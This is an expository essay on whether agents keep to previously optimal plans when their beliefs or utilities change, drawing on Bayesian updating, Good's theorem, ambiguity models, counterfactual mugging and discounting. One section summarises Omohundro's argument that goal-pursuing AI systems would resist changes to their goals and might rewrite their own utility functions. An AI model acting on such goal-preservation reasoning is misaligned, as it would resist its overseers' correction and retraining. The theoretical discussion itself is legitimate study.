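# Whether agents that update beliefs and utilities keep choosing previously optimal actions

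## The question, and the terms needed to state it

Decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards) both study agents, which are people, firms or programs that choose actions based on what they expect and want. In the standard account, an agent has a belief, which assigns probabilities to what may happen, and a utility function, which assigns each course of events a number for how good it would be. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities. Beliefs can change, as when a doctor reads a test result, and so can utility functions, as when a person's tastes shift with age or an engineer rewrites a program's objective. The question is whether the agent still chooses the action or plan that was best before such a change.

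An action that was optimal when an agent chose it may not remain optimal after the agent's beliefs or utilities change. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, an essay in philosophical decision theory, explains that an option's expected utility is defined by the decision maker's beliefs and desires, so it may change when they do. Some options even cause that change. For example, someone who takes a job in a distant city may come to like cities, and the job then looks better than it did when they decided. The essay argues that the rule "maximise expected utility" is insufficient for such choices because it gives no guidance on how to count an option's effect on its own expected utility.

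### Histories, beliefs and utility functions

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) provides definitions that make the question precise while assuming very little about the world. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. The history, written $h$, is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A belief is a function that maps a history and a next action to probabilities for the next observation.

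On this definition, the function stays fixed while the agent learns. The history grows, and the function returns different probabilities for the longer history than it did for the shorter one. When those probabilities follow Bayes' rule, the update is called conditioning, and this is usually all that "the agent's beliefs have changed" means.

The utility function $u$ scores histories. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, it gives a number between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent cares about the sum of these scores over time, with later scores reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1. The first score counts in full, the second is multiplied by $\gamma$, and the third by $\gamma^2$, so the sum can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum is 10, and all the scores from the fiftieth step onward can change the total by at most about 0.06. Reinforcement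 learning is the special case in which each observation contains a numerical reward and the score is the last reward received. There, the function that scores single steps is called a reward function.

A discounted sum is convenient, but it does not fit every agent's goals. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let the utility function score an entire history at once and recover the discounted sum as a special case. This generalisation requires an explicit choice, left implicit in the sum, about what a history is worth if it breaks off. In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 1 at every step, or try for a reward of 2 with an even chance each time that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always gambling is worth 2/3. The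 value of 2/3 counts everything after the end as zero, and a utility function that scored early endings differently could reverse the order.

### Policies, V-values and Q-values

A policy, or plan, is a rule $\pi$ that names an action for every history. It covers contingencies that never arise as well as those that do. The V-value $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$ from history $h$ on. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(h,a)$ is the expected utility of first taking action $a$ at $h$, whether or not $\pi$ names it, and following $\pi$ from then on. Each is defined through the other:

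$$Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\;\big|\;h,a\,\big], \qquad V^{\pi}(h) = Q^{\pi}(h,\pi(h)).$$

Here $e$ is the next observation, and $hae$ is the history $h$ with action $a$ and observation $e$ added. The value of an action is its expected immediate score plus the discounted value of the history it leads to. The value of a history is the value of the action the policy takes there. $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the highest values that any policy can reach, and an agent acts optimally if at each history it takes an action that maximises $Q^*(h,a)$. If several actions tie for the maximum, the agent can switch between them without any loss.

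Most textbooks write the same two equations with a state $s$ (the current condition of the world) in place of the history. *9.5 Decision Processes*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, does so, and little is lost if the agent can fully see the current state. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if transitions and rewards depend only on the current state, and in the same way at all times, then some optimal policy also depends only on the current state. Using the history is safer for an agent whose beliefs change. For example, a field looks the same to a farmer before and after she hears the weather forecast, but her history differs, and so may her best action.

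By the definition of a policy, an agent can change its behaviour while following the same policy. Q-learning and SARSA are two standard algorithms that revise their estimates of Q as rewards come in, so the action they take in a given state changes with experience. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a program still follows a single policy, because one rule determines its action from its history, and its behaviour changes because that history changes.

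### Three things "keeps choosing" can mean

An agent might keep choosing previously optimal actions in three senses. It might repeat the same act, waiting today because it settled on waiting yesterday. It might follow the same plan, doing whatever yesterday's policy prescribes for the history that has since unfolded, which may be something it would not have done yesterday. Or it might take the action that yesterday's utility function ranks best given what the agent believes today. People confuse these senses, and many disagreements about whether rational agents are "stable" result from that confusion.

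A farmer can harvest now, which is worth 6 to her, or wait. Waiting is worth 10 if the weather stays dry and 0 if it rains. (Dividing these figures by 10 would fit them to the scale above without changing any choice.) She puts the chance of rain at 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, so without further information she should wait.

Before she decides, however, she can listen to a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not rain is coming. The probability that it predicts rain is 0.38, the sum of the probability that rain is coming and the forecaster is right ($0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$) and the probability that the day will be dry and the forecaster is wrong ($0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$). If she hears "rain", the chance of rain rises to $0.24/0.38$, or about 0.63, and the value of waiting falls to 3.68. Harvesting, still worth 6, is now the better act. If she hears "dry",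 the chance of rain drops to about 0.10 and waiting is worth 9.03.

She has four plans to choose from. Harvesting whatever she hears is worth 6, and waiting whatever she hears is worth 7. Harvesting on "rain" and waiting on "dry" is worth

$$0.38 \times 6 + 0.62 \times 9.03 \approx 7.88,$$

and the reverse plan is worth 5.12. The sum for the best plan is the recursion at work, with $\gamma = 1$ because a day's delay costs her nothing: listening earns no utility of its own, so its Q-value is the average of the V-values of the two histories to which it can lead.

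Suppose that she hears "rain" and harvests. At breakfast she would have said that waiting was best, so she has not chosen the act that was best then, but she has followed her plan. She has also served her earlier utility function, because it has not changed. Given the forecast, it assigns harvesting an expected utility of 6 and waiting 3.68. Switching acts is consistent, and it makes her plan worth 0.88 more than waiting whatever the forecast. Good's theorem generalises the point to any free evidence that an agent can condition on.

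The textbook that defines Q on states also works through a similar case in section *12.3 Sequential Decisions*. Rain again has a chance of 0.3, and the agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Without a forecast, leaving it at home is best, with an expected utility of 70 against 35 for taking it. With a forecast that can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, there are eight policies, and the best is to take the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy, which has an expected utility of 77. A rainy forecast raises the chance of rain to 0.72, and taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 56 against 28 for leaving it, so the best act again changes to the one the policy already prescribed.

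### When the farmer's utility changes

Now suppose the farmer's tastes change overnight, so that harvesting early is worth 8 to her. The grain and the money are the same as before, but she now minds the risk of losing the crop less than she enjoys having the work done. The example needs a change of taste because a higher offer for early grain would be news about the world, and her old utility function might also have ranked early harvesting higher given that news.

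| What she has heard | Chance of rain | Waiting | Harvesting, old utility | Harvesting, new utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 7.00 | 6 | 8 |
| "Rain" | 0.63 | 3.68 | 6 | 8 |
| "Dry" | 0.10 | 9.03 | 6 | 8 |

If she hears the forecast, the change in her utility function doesn't affect what she does. After "rain" she still harvests. After "dry" she still waits, because waiting is worth 9.03 to her and harvesting is worth 8. Her plan would change only if harvesting were worth more than 9.03 to her.

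If the radio is broken and no forecast comes, her choice does change. Waiting is now worth 7 and harvesting 8, so she harvests, although her earlier utility function ranks waiting first, by 7 to 6. Whether she has followed her earlier plan depends on what she could plan. If the change of taste took her by surprise, the plan was to wait, and she has broken it. But suppose that on Monday she saw the change coming and knew that on Tuesday nobody would hold her to a plan. She could not then expect to carry out a plan to wait, and the best plan she could expect to carry out included harvesting on Tuesday. When she harvests, she follows that plan but does not choose the action that her earlier utility function ranks first.

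The difference affects what the farmer should do on Monday. By Monday's utility, the harvest she foresees is worth 6 and waiting is worth 7, so she should be willing to give up anything less than 1 to make herself wait, for instance by lending the harvester to a neighbour until the weekend. A farmer whose beliefs alone are about to change has no such motive and is glad to decide on Tuesday, when she will know more and want the same things.

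### Why the question arose in AI

The farmer who lends out her harvester is acting on the same reasoning that made this a question about machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that capable AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect their goals. A system that pursues a goal and can alter its own software will judge those alterations, like any other actions, by their consequences. An improvement to its learning helps it for the rest of its existence. A change to its goal does lasting damage, because every later action will aim at something else and so will be poor by the system's current goal. In a 2008 conference talk, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the milder example of a chess robot that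 would resist having checkers added to its utility function because it would then play less chess.

This is a claim about serving the earlier utility function, and the system may still act differently over time. A chess robot that protects its goal, for example, will change its openings as it learns. The claim applies only to a system that foresees how the alteration will change its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues later included these two conditions in a theorem about self-modifying agents.

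Omohundro also had to explain why a system would have a definite utility function to protect. In the talk he argued that inconsistent preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep spending money to move from one city to the next, and rivals can profit from this. He argued that a system able to inspect its own design would remove such weaknesses before anyone found them, if this did not take too many resources, and would end up close to the expected-utility maximiser of economics. This prediction about self-improvement is more open to doubt than the argument about goals that follows it.

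He allowed for exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which its stored copy reads zero. A function might take up so much memory that the system gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a taste for retaliating even when doing so harms itself, then show the changed function to its opponent as a deterrent. In each case, the system rewrites its utility function because doing so ranks highest under its current one.

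## Changing beliefs: when a plan survives new evidence

The farmer who harvests after hearing "rain" is keeping to her plan, and this doesn't depend on her particular numbers. If an agent keeps its utility function and updates its beliefs by conditioning, the plan that was best before the evidence is still best after it. The proof relies on premises that agents can fail to meet.

### Why the best plan stays best

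Written out as a sum over the possible observations $e$, the V-value of a policy $\pi$ that prescribes action $a$ at history $h$ is

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid h,a)\,\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big].$$

Each observation contributes one term, weighted by its probability. What the plan prescribes after "rain" affects the "rain" term and no other.

Now suppose that $\pi$ is the best plan at $h$, but that after some observation $e^*$ of positive probability another plan $\pi'$ would do better. Build a new plan that copies $\pi$ everywhere except after $e^*$, where it copies $\pi'$. At $h$, the new plan is worth more than $\pi$ by

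$$\gamma\,P(e^* \mid h,a)\,\big[\,V^{\pi'}(hae^*) - V^{\pi}(hae^*)\,\big].$$

All three factors are positive, so $\pi$ was not the best plan. A plan can therefore be best in advance only if it is best after every observation that has positive probability. The same argument applies to later observations. An improvement $k$ steps ahead adds less value, because it is discounted by $\gamma^k$ and the agent may never get that far, but it still raises the value of the whole plan as long as the plan can lead there.

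If the farmer planned to wait whatever the forecast, harvesting after "rain" would be such an improvement. It would add 0.88, which is the probability of hearing "rain" times her gain from then harvesting instead of waiting, $0.38 \times (6 - 3.68)$.

The proof assumes that the utility function is the same before and after the observation. It also assumes that the agent has a single set of probabilities, gave the observation a nonzero probability, and updates by conditioning. Finally, the payoff after one observation must not depend on what the agent would have done after another. This last assumption is easy to overlook because it always holds when the observation is a weather forecast.

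### Why consistency requires Bayes' rule

Economists instead start with an agent whose later choices agree with its earlier plans, and ask how it must be updating its beliefs. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, define dynamic consistency using two plans that differ only in what they prescribe after one signal. If the agent prefers one of these plans in advance, then after the signal it must prefer what that plan prescribes.

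An agent that maximises expected utility and satisfies this condition must update by Bayes' rule. Epstein and Le Breton stated the idea in the title of a 1993 paper, *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian*, and Ghirardato proved it for expected-utility maximisers in 2002. Noor and Yang's version has three steps. First, when the agent compares the two plans in advance, everything they have in common cancels, leaving a comparison of expected utilities under the old probabilities conditioned on the signal. Second, dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank its options the same way after the signal. Third, two expected-utility rankings that share a utility function and agree about every pair of options must use the same probabilities, so the new beliefs are the old ones conditioned on the signal.

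A farmer who breaks the rule loses by it. Suppose that at breakfast she believes the forecaster is right 80% of the time, so she plans to harvest if she hears "rain". When she hears "rain", she under-reacts and puts the chance of rain at 0.37 instead of 0.63. Waiting now seems to be worth 6.33, compared with 6 for harvesting, so she waits. She also waits after "dry". By her breakfast beliefs, the lapse loses her 0.88, and if she had foreseen it she would have paid up to that amount to bind herself to the plan. She had the same motive for lending out the harvester when her tastes were about to change, but here the cause is a fault in how she learns.

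However, a belief of 0.37 does not by itself show that she made a mistake. Another farmer might think from the start that the forecaster is genuine with probability 1/4 and otherwise tosses a coin. That farmer would correctly reach 0.37 by conditioning on "rain". She already planned at breakfast to wait whatever she heard, and she keeps to that plan.

Noor and Yang restate the converse in a way that allows for this second farmer. They prove that an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule on some subjective, possibly wrong, view of how the signal arises, and that its preferences before the signal determine this view uniquely. In their main model, the agent gives weight $\tau$, its degree of trust, to the official description of the signal and the remaining weight to an alternative. Rare messages can then arouse suspicion. For example, an email from a colleague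 asking for money is so improbable that the recipient may reasonably suspect a scam.

So dynamic consistency is an internal standard, which an agent can meet even when her beliefs are wrong. Noor and Yang describe a student whose adviser gives favourable feedback freely. The student overestimates how often the adviser criticises, so criticism surprises her less than it should, and she marks her work down too little when she receives it. On average, her opinion of her work rises. An observer who knew the adviser's habits could predict this rise, but the student can't, and she never departs from a plan.

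Some methods of learning look consistent but are not conditioning. Statisticians sometimes score each candidate parameter by a loss, a measure of how badly it fits the data, and shrink its weight exponentially as the loss grows. Processing Monday's data and then Tuesday's gives the same weights as processing both together. But McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that the weights are ordinary Bayesian beliefs only when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, up to scale and a term that does not involve the parameter. One of their examples estimates the spread $\sigma$ of normally distributed data with the loss $\sum y_i^2/2\sigma^2$, which omits the term $n\log\sigma$ that the normal distribution requires. Without that term, a larger spread has a smaller loss whatever the data. McAlinn and Takanashi treat such weights as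 a rule for choosing among actions at random. The converse theorem does not guarantee that an agent who bets on them as if they were beliefs will keep to its plans.

### Good's theorem on free evidence

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that an agent that will use evidence well should want it, because basing a decision on more evidence never lowers its expected utility and can raise it. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

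Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let $H_i$ be the hypotheses, $E_k$ the possible results of a free observation, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true. Write $f(j,k)=\sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)u_{ij}$ for what act $j$ contributes to expected utility through result $k$. An agent that decides without looking must choose one act for all the results, and gets the right-hand side below. An agent that looks can choose a different act for each result, and gets the left-hand side:

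$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

The inequality holds because the agent that looks could still choose the same act whatever the result. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best after every result. For the farmer, they differ by the 0.88 she gains from the forecast. If harvesting were worth 3 instead of 6, waiting would be best after either forecast, and she would gain nothing from listening.

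Others saw this before Good. Torsell reports that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, which Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which extends Good's theorem from facts to values, the theorem requires dynamic consistency, probabilities that add up properly even over infinitely many possibilities, and states of the world that are independent of the agent's acts. To see why consistency is needed, suppose the farmer knows that she will take the forecast the wrong way round, harvesting on "dry" and waiting on "rain". That plan is worth 5.12, so she should turn the radio off, and would be right to give up as much as 1.88 to keep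 it off.

The other conditions fail in less obvious ways. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, but before choosing she can read a plot summary that reveals the villain. If she does, she will read the biography and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the novel. The information is free, but it spoils the novel. The Q-value recursion gives the right answer as long as it treats reading the summary as an action with consequences. Good's proof omits those consequences because it assumes that an act has the same utility in a given state whether or not the agent has gathered information first.

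In another of the essay's cases, the agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put \$1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and \$2 in the white box if she did not. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely, so by his present beliefs the black box is worth 50 cents and the white box \$1. If he does not look, he will take the white box. If he looks, he will infer that the predictor expected it and take the black box. He should therefore not look, even though looking is free and the weather has nothing to do with the boxes. This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent judges an act by what it would cause and treats the contents of the boxes as already settled.

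### Observations that the agent thought impossible

In the proof that the best plan stays best, the gain from improving the plan after $e^*$ is proportional to the probability of $e^*$. If that probability is zero, the plan can prescribe anything at all after $e^*$ and still be best in advance. Conditioning cannot help the agent judge what to do then, because Bayes' rule would have it divide zero by zero. (With continuous observations, such as an exact temperature, every single reading has probability zero. The theorem then says that the plan stays best after all readings except for a set whose total probability is zero.)

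*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) uses the story of a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He is certain that people will hunt the snakes for the bounty and wipe them out, and he expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras for the reward, some of the snakes escape, and the payoff is −5. He had given this outcome no chance, so he cannot use his old beliefs to decide what to do next.

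Halpern and colleagues supply the missing beliefs with a conditional probability system, an idea that goes back to Popper and de Finetti. This system gives the agent a set of probabilities for every event, including events the agent considers impossible, and requires these sets to agree with one another wherever Bayes' rule applies. In the example, the governor's fallback beliefs happen to be correct, and he withdraws the bounty, though he had not planned to. The fallback beliefs are the modeller's description of how he will react, and he need not be aware of them beforehand.

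Nothing in the agent's earlier preferences determines what the fallback beliefs should be. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) show how much freedom this leaves in *Inertial Updating*, where an agent adopts the belief closest to its old one among those that fit the evidence, and different measures of distance produce different rules. One rule applies Bayes' rule where possible and otherwise switches to a second, reserve prior. Another uses ordinary geometric distance, which always gives an answer but departs from Bayes' rule even after unsurprising evidence. If three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the agent learns that the first is false, Bayes' rule gives the others 0.6 and 0.4, while the geometric rule gives them 0.55 and 0.45.

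An agent can avoid the difficulty by giving every possibility a nonzero probability. But it must first think of every possibility, and the governor, for example, had not thought of snake farms.

### Several priors and the Ellsberg urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. He used it to distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single probability for black can explain both choices, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely.

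A standard model of these choices is maxmin expected utility, in which the agent has a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Here there is one prior for each possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60. If the prize is worth 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0. A bet on "black or yellow" wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the proportions, so it is worth 2/3. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth only 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls.

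Someone then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule. The chance of red becomes 30/(30 + b), where b is the number of black balls, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The bet on "red or yellow" now wins only on red, with a worst-case chance of 1/3, while the bet on "black or yellow" wins only on black, with a worst-case chance of 0. The agent preferred "black or yellow" before the announcement and prefers "red or yellow" after it. Both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, work through the same reversal for a panel of climate experts who disagree, with low, medium and high climate sensitivity in place of the three colours.

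| Bet | Worst case before | Worst case after "not yellow" | Worst case before, with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The plan fails because a worst case, unlike an expected value, does not split into separate terms. Before the announcement, yellow balls make up for any shortage of black ones. After the announcement of "not yellow", they no longer do, and the agent's worst case is an urn with no black balls.

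The trouble comes from ignoring outcomes that can no longer happen, a principle economists call consequentialism, rather than from updating each prior separately. Once the ball is known not to be yellow, choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" is the same as choosing between red and black. If the agent ignores what it would have won on yellow, it must choose the same way in both cases, so it must go against one of its two earlier preferences.

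Such an agent may also refuse free information. If it chooses now, it can bet on "black or yellow" and be sure of a 2/3 chance of winning. It knows that if it first hears whether the ball is yellow, it will switch to the bet on red after "not yellow", and by its present standard that plan is worth only 1/3 of the prize. It would therefore give up as much as a third of the prize to avoid hearing. *Can free evidence be bad?* reaches the same conclusion more generally, that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules for them. The essay notes that the result depends on how such an agent approaches a sequence of decisions, and an agent that could hold itself to its plan would not be worse off for hearing the announcement.

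#### Changing the set of priors

In 2003, Epstein and Schneider proposed fixing this by requiring the set of priors to be rectangular. This means that if the agent combines the probability of an observation from one prior with the beliefs that follow it from another, the combination is also in the set. The agent can then work out the worst case one observation at a time, because it can choose the worst prior for each one independently.

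Bastianello and colleagues apply the repair to the urn by adding every missing combination. One combination takes the chance of yellow from an urn with 60 yellow balls and the chance of red given "not yellow" from an urn with no yellow balls, which gives red a probability of $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$. With the enlarged set, "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 and "black or yellow" is worth 0 both before and after the announcement, so the reversal disappears.

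This repair has serious drawbacks. The agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red, yet it must now treat 1/9 as a possible probability of drawing red. It also comes to prefer a bet on red, which wins on 30 balls, to a bet on "black or yellow", which wins on 60. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as reflecting the extra ambiguity that the coming announcement creates. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, whom they quote, would require dynamic consistency only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. A preference for 30 winning balls over 60 is hard to defend, and it suggests that dynamic consistency is not always worth preserving. The repair also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If the announcement were going to be "red" or "not red", the original set would already be rectangular and would need no repair.

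#### Letting the old plan guide the update

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007, 2009) keep the original set of priors and change how the agent updates it. Their update depends on the options the agent had and the choices it has already made, as Kovach explains in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2015). An agent that planned to bet on "black or yellow" must update so that this bet remains best. After an announcement that the ball is not yellow, it might drop every prior with fewer than 30 black balls. The worst-case probability of winning is then 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent keeps its bet. An agent that had chosen red over black would update differently after the same announcement.

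For the agent's behaviour, this amounts to sticking to the plan, and Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, treats the two as equivalent. Cheng also shows how inconsistency can harm an agent when someone else controls the information. In Cheng's example, a voter prefers a new policy and a politician wants to keep the status quo. With ordinary probabilistic information, the politician can get the voter to choose the status quo at most three quarters of the time. But the politician can also promise a message that fully reveals the facts without saying which message means what. A voter who updates prior by prior then chooses the status quo every time, although in advance she would have preferred to always choose the new policy. This tactic does not work on a voter who keeps to her plan.

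Kovach, by contrast, defends some reversals as good learning. In his example, three experts give a saver different forecasts, and she then learns that the economy is not growing. One expert had given this a probability of 5/12, and another had given it 11/12. Kovach lets her drop any expert whose probability for what happened was below a set fraction of the highest one. If that fraction is one half, she drops the first expert, since 5/12 is less than half of 11/12. She may then reverse an earlier choice because she has learned which experts to trust. An agent with a single prior would have built this lesson into its plan from the start, but the maxmin agent cannot, because it has no probabilities over its priors.

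### Learning when the true model is missing

An agent can follow its plan perfectly and still never settle on an action. Halpern and colleagues give an example with two actions, right and left, and an agent that considers two causal models. In one model, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%. The other model reverses these figures. In fact, each action succeeds half the time, but the agent gives the true model no probability.

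If the agent starts by choosing right, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the "right is better" model by $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$, and each failure multiplies them by $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. Successes and failures are equally common in the long run, and one of each multiplies the odds by 0.75. The agent gradually becomes convinced that left is better and switches. The same thing then happens with left, so the agent goes back and forth forever.

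Every observation in this example has positive probability under both models, so no observation makes the agent drop either one. The agent conditions correctly, its utility function is fixed, and its policy prescribes each switch. The switching does no harm here because both actions are equally good. If each switch reduced utility and the agent wrongly expected later gains to make up for it, the losses could add up.

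An agent with a wrong model can also keep choosing the same action forever. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as the tribe expects, so its beliefs never change. The tribe would learn the truth only by skipping the ritual, which it believes would be a disaster. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the action the agent considers best produces no evidence that would change its mind about that action.

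They also prove that the agent's behaviour eventually stops changing if the world is deterministic, the agent considers finitely many models including the true one, and it always breaks ties in the same way. Each change of belief then permanently rules out at least one model, so the agent's beliefs can change only finitely many times. The agent may still settle on a bad action, so stable behaviour is poor evidence that its beliefs are right.

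### Counterfactual mugging: when the branches depend on each other

The cases so far involve beliefs that are missing, imprecise or wrong. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, the agent's beliefs are accurate and precise, but it will not want to carry out the best plan. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent \$10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the \$100 on tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

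Before the toss, a plan to pay on tails is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 = 4{,}950,$$

while a plan to refuse is worth nothing. After tails, paying loses \$100 and refusing loses nothing. So the plan that was best in advance is not best after an observation that had a probability of one half, which the earlier proof seemed to rule out.

The proof fails at the step that builds the improved plan. Replacing "pay" with "refuse" after tails saves \$100 with probability 1/2, an expected gain of \$50. The proof assumes that this change leaves the heads branch as it was, but here it also removes the \$10,000 prize from that branch, an expected loss of \$5,000. The formal definitions of belief and utility used so far cannot represent this case, because nothing in them depends on what the policy would do in a history that did not occur.

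The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it is right with probability $q$ whatever the agent's plan, paying is the better plan when $5{,}000(2q-1) > 50$, which means when $q$ is above 50.5%.

Defenders of updating reply that the agent should refuse, because the coin has landed and paying the \$100 will now benefit no one. They can agree that before the toss the agent should have bound itself to pay if it had the chance, just as the farmer should lend out her harvester. On their view, this shows that the ability to commit can be valuable, but not that an agent who made no commitment has a reason to pay now. An updating agent would also prefer to settle the payment before it learns how the coin landed, so this is another case in which free evidence does harm.

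Those who keep to the plan reply that an agent has a faulty decision rule if it needs outside help to follow the policy it already knows is best. An agent using Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, also proposed in 2009, chooses the policy that is best by its prior beliefs and follows it whatever it has since observed. It pays the \$100 without a contract, and over many such tosses it ends up far richer than an agent that updates. In ordinary problems like the farmer's, where no branch affects another, the two agents behave identically.

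The dispute is about whether an agent should still follow the plan that looked best before it learned more. The case for paying is fairly strong if the agent existed before the coin toss and could have promised to pay. It is weaker if the agent came into existence after the toss, or if the "coin" is a fact of arithmetic that the agent has since worked out. Such an agent would be paying for the sake of a possibility that it never had reason to take seriously, or that it now knows to be a contradiction. An updateless agent must also choose a prior to keep using, and if that prior was badly mistaken, the agent may keep making bad choices even after the evidence has revealed the mistake.

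## Preferences that change on a predictable schedule

The dispute about keeping to an old plan also arises when an agent learns nothing new but weighs the same rewards differently as they come closer. Suppose a woman holds a voucher that she can cash for 10 units of utility on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. She halves the value of any reward that is not due today, however far off it is, a pattern economists call present bias. On day 0, the 10 is worth 5 to her and the 15 is worth 7.5, so she plans to wait for the 15. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth its full 10 and the larger one is still worth 7.5, so she now prefers the smaller one.

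She likes the rewards as much as before, so her reward function is the same, but her utility function has changed because it includes the weights she puts on rewards at different dates. The proof that the best plan stays best after new evidence therefore does not apply to her. She can work out on day 0 exactly when her ranking will flip.

The flip also depends on the size of the later reward. If that reward were more than 20, she would wait on day 10 too, and if it were less than 10, she would never plan to wait. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* uses "effective consistency" for cases like these, in which tastes change but the agent does not revise the plan.

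### Which discount functions leave the plan alone

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will keep to it if everything turns out as expected. He distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. Someone may value champagne on 26 September more because it is her birthday, and that weight stays the same as the date approaches. She may also value it less because it is months away, and only this second kind of discounting can lead her to change her plan, because the weight changes every day.

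Strotz proved that if the weight an agent gives to future utility depends only on the delay, she is sure to keep to her plan only when she discounts at a constant rate. At a constant rate, she gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1957 as she did in 1956, so she still divides her spending between those two years in the same way.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this result to agents whose way of discounting can change with age. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. Counting from time 0, the agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

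$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^0_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

In words, each later discount function must be a rescaled copy of the first one over the time that remains.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan is still the best. To prove the converse, Lattimore and Hutter have the agent choose between one reward at time $t_1$ and another at $t_2$, sized so that the first discount function ranks them equally. A consistent agent must still rank them equally at time $k$, because otherwise a slight change in one reward would make the agent reverse its original preference. The two weights must therefore have the same ratio at time $k$ as they did at the start. This holds for every pair of dates, so the weights at time $k$ are the original weights multiplied by a single number.

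The voucher holder fails this test. On day 0 she gives days 10 and 11 a weight of 0.5 each. On day 10 her weight for day 10 has doubled to 1, while her weight for day 11 is still 0.5.

Exponential discounting passes this test with $\alpha_k = \gamma^{-k}$, because $d^k_t = \gamma^{t-k} = \gamma^{-k}\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two rewards are worth 3.49 and 4.71 on day 0, and 10 and 13.5 on day 10. The later reward is worth 1.35 times the earlier one on both days. An exponential discounter can be very impatient and still follow her plan. With $\gamma = 0.6$, she would prefer the 10 on day 10 and would have planned from the start to take it.

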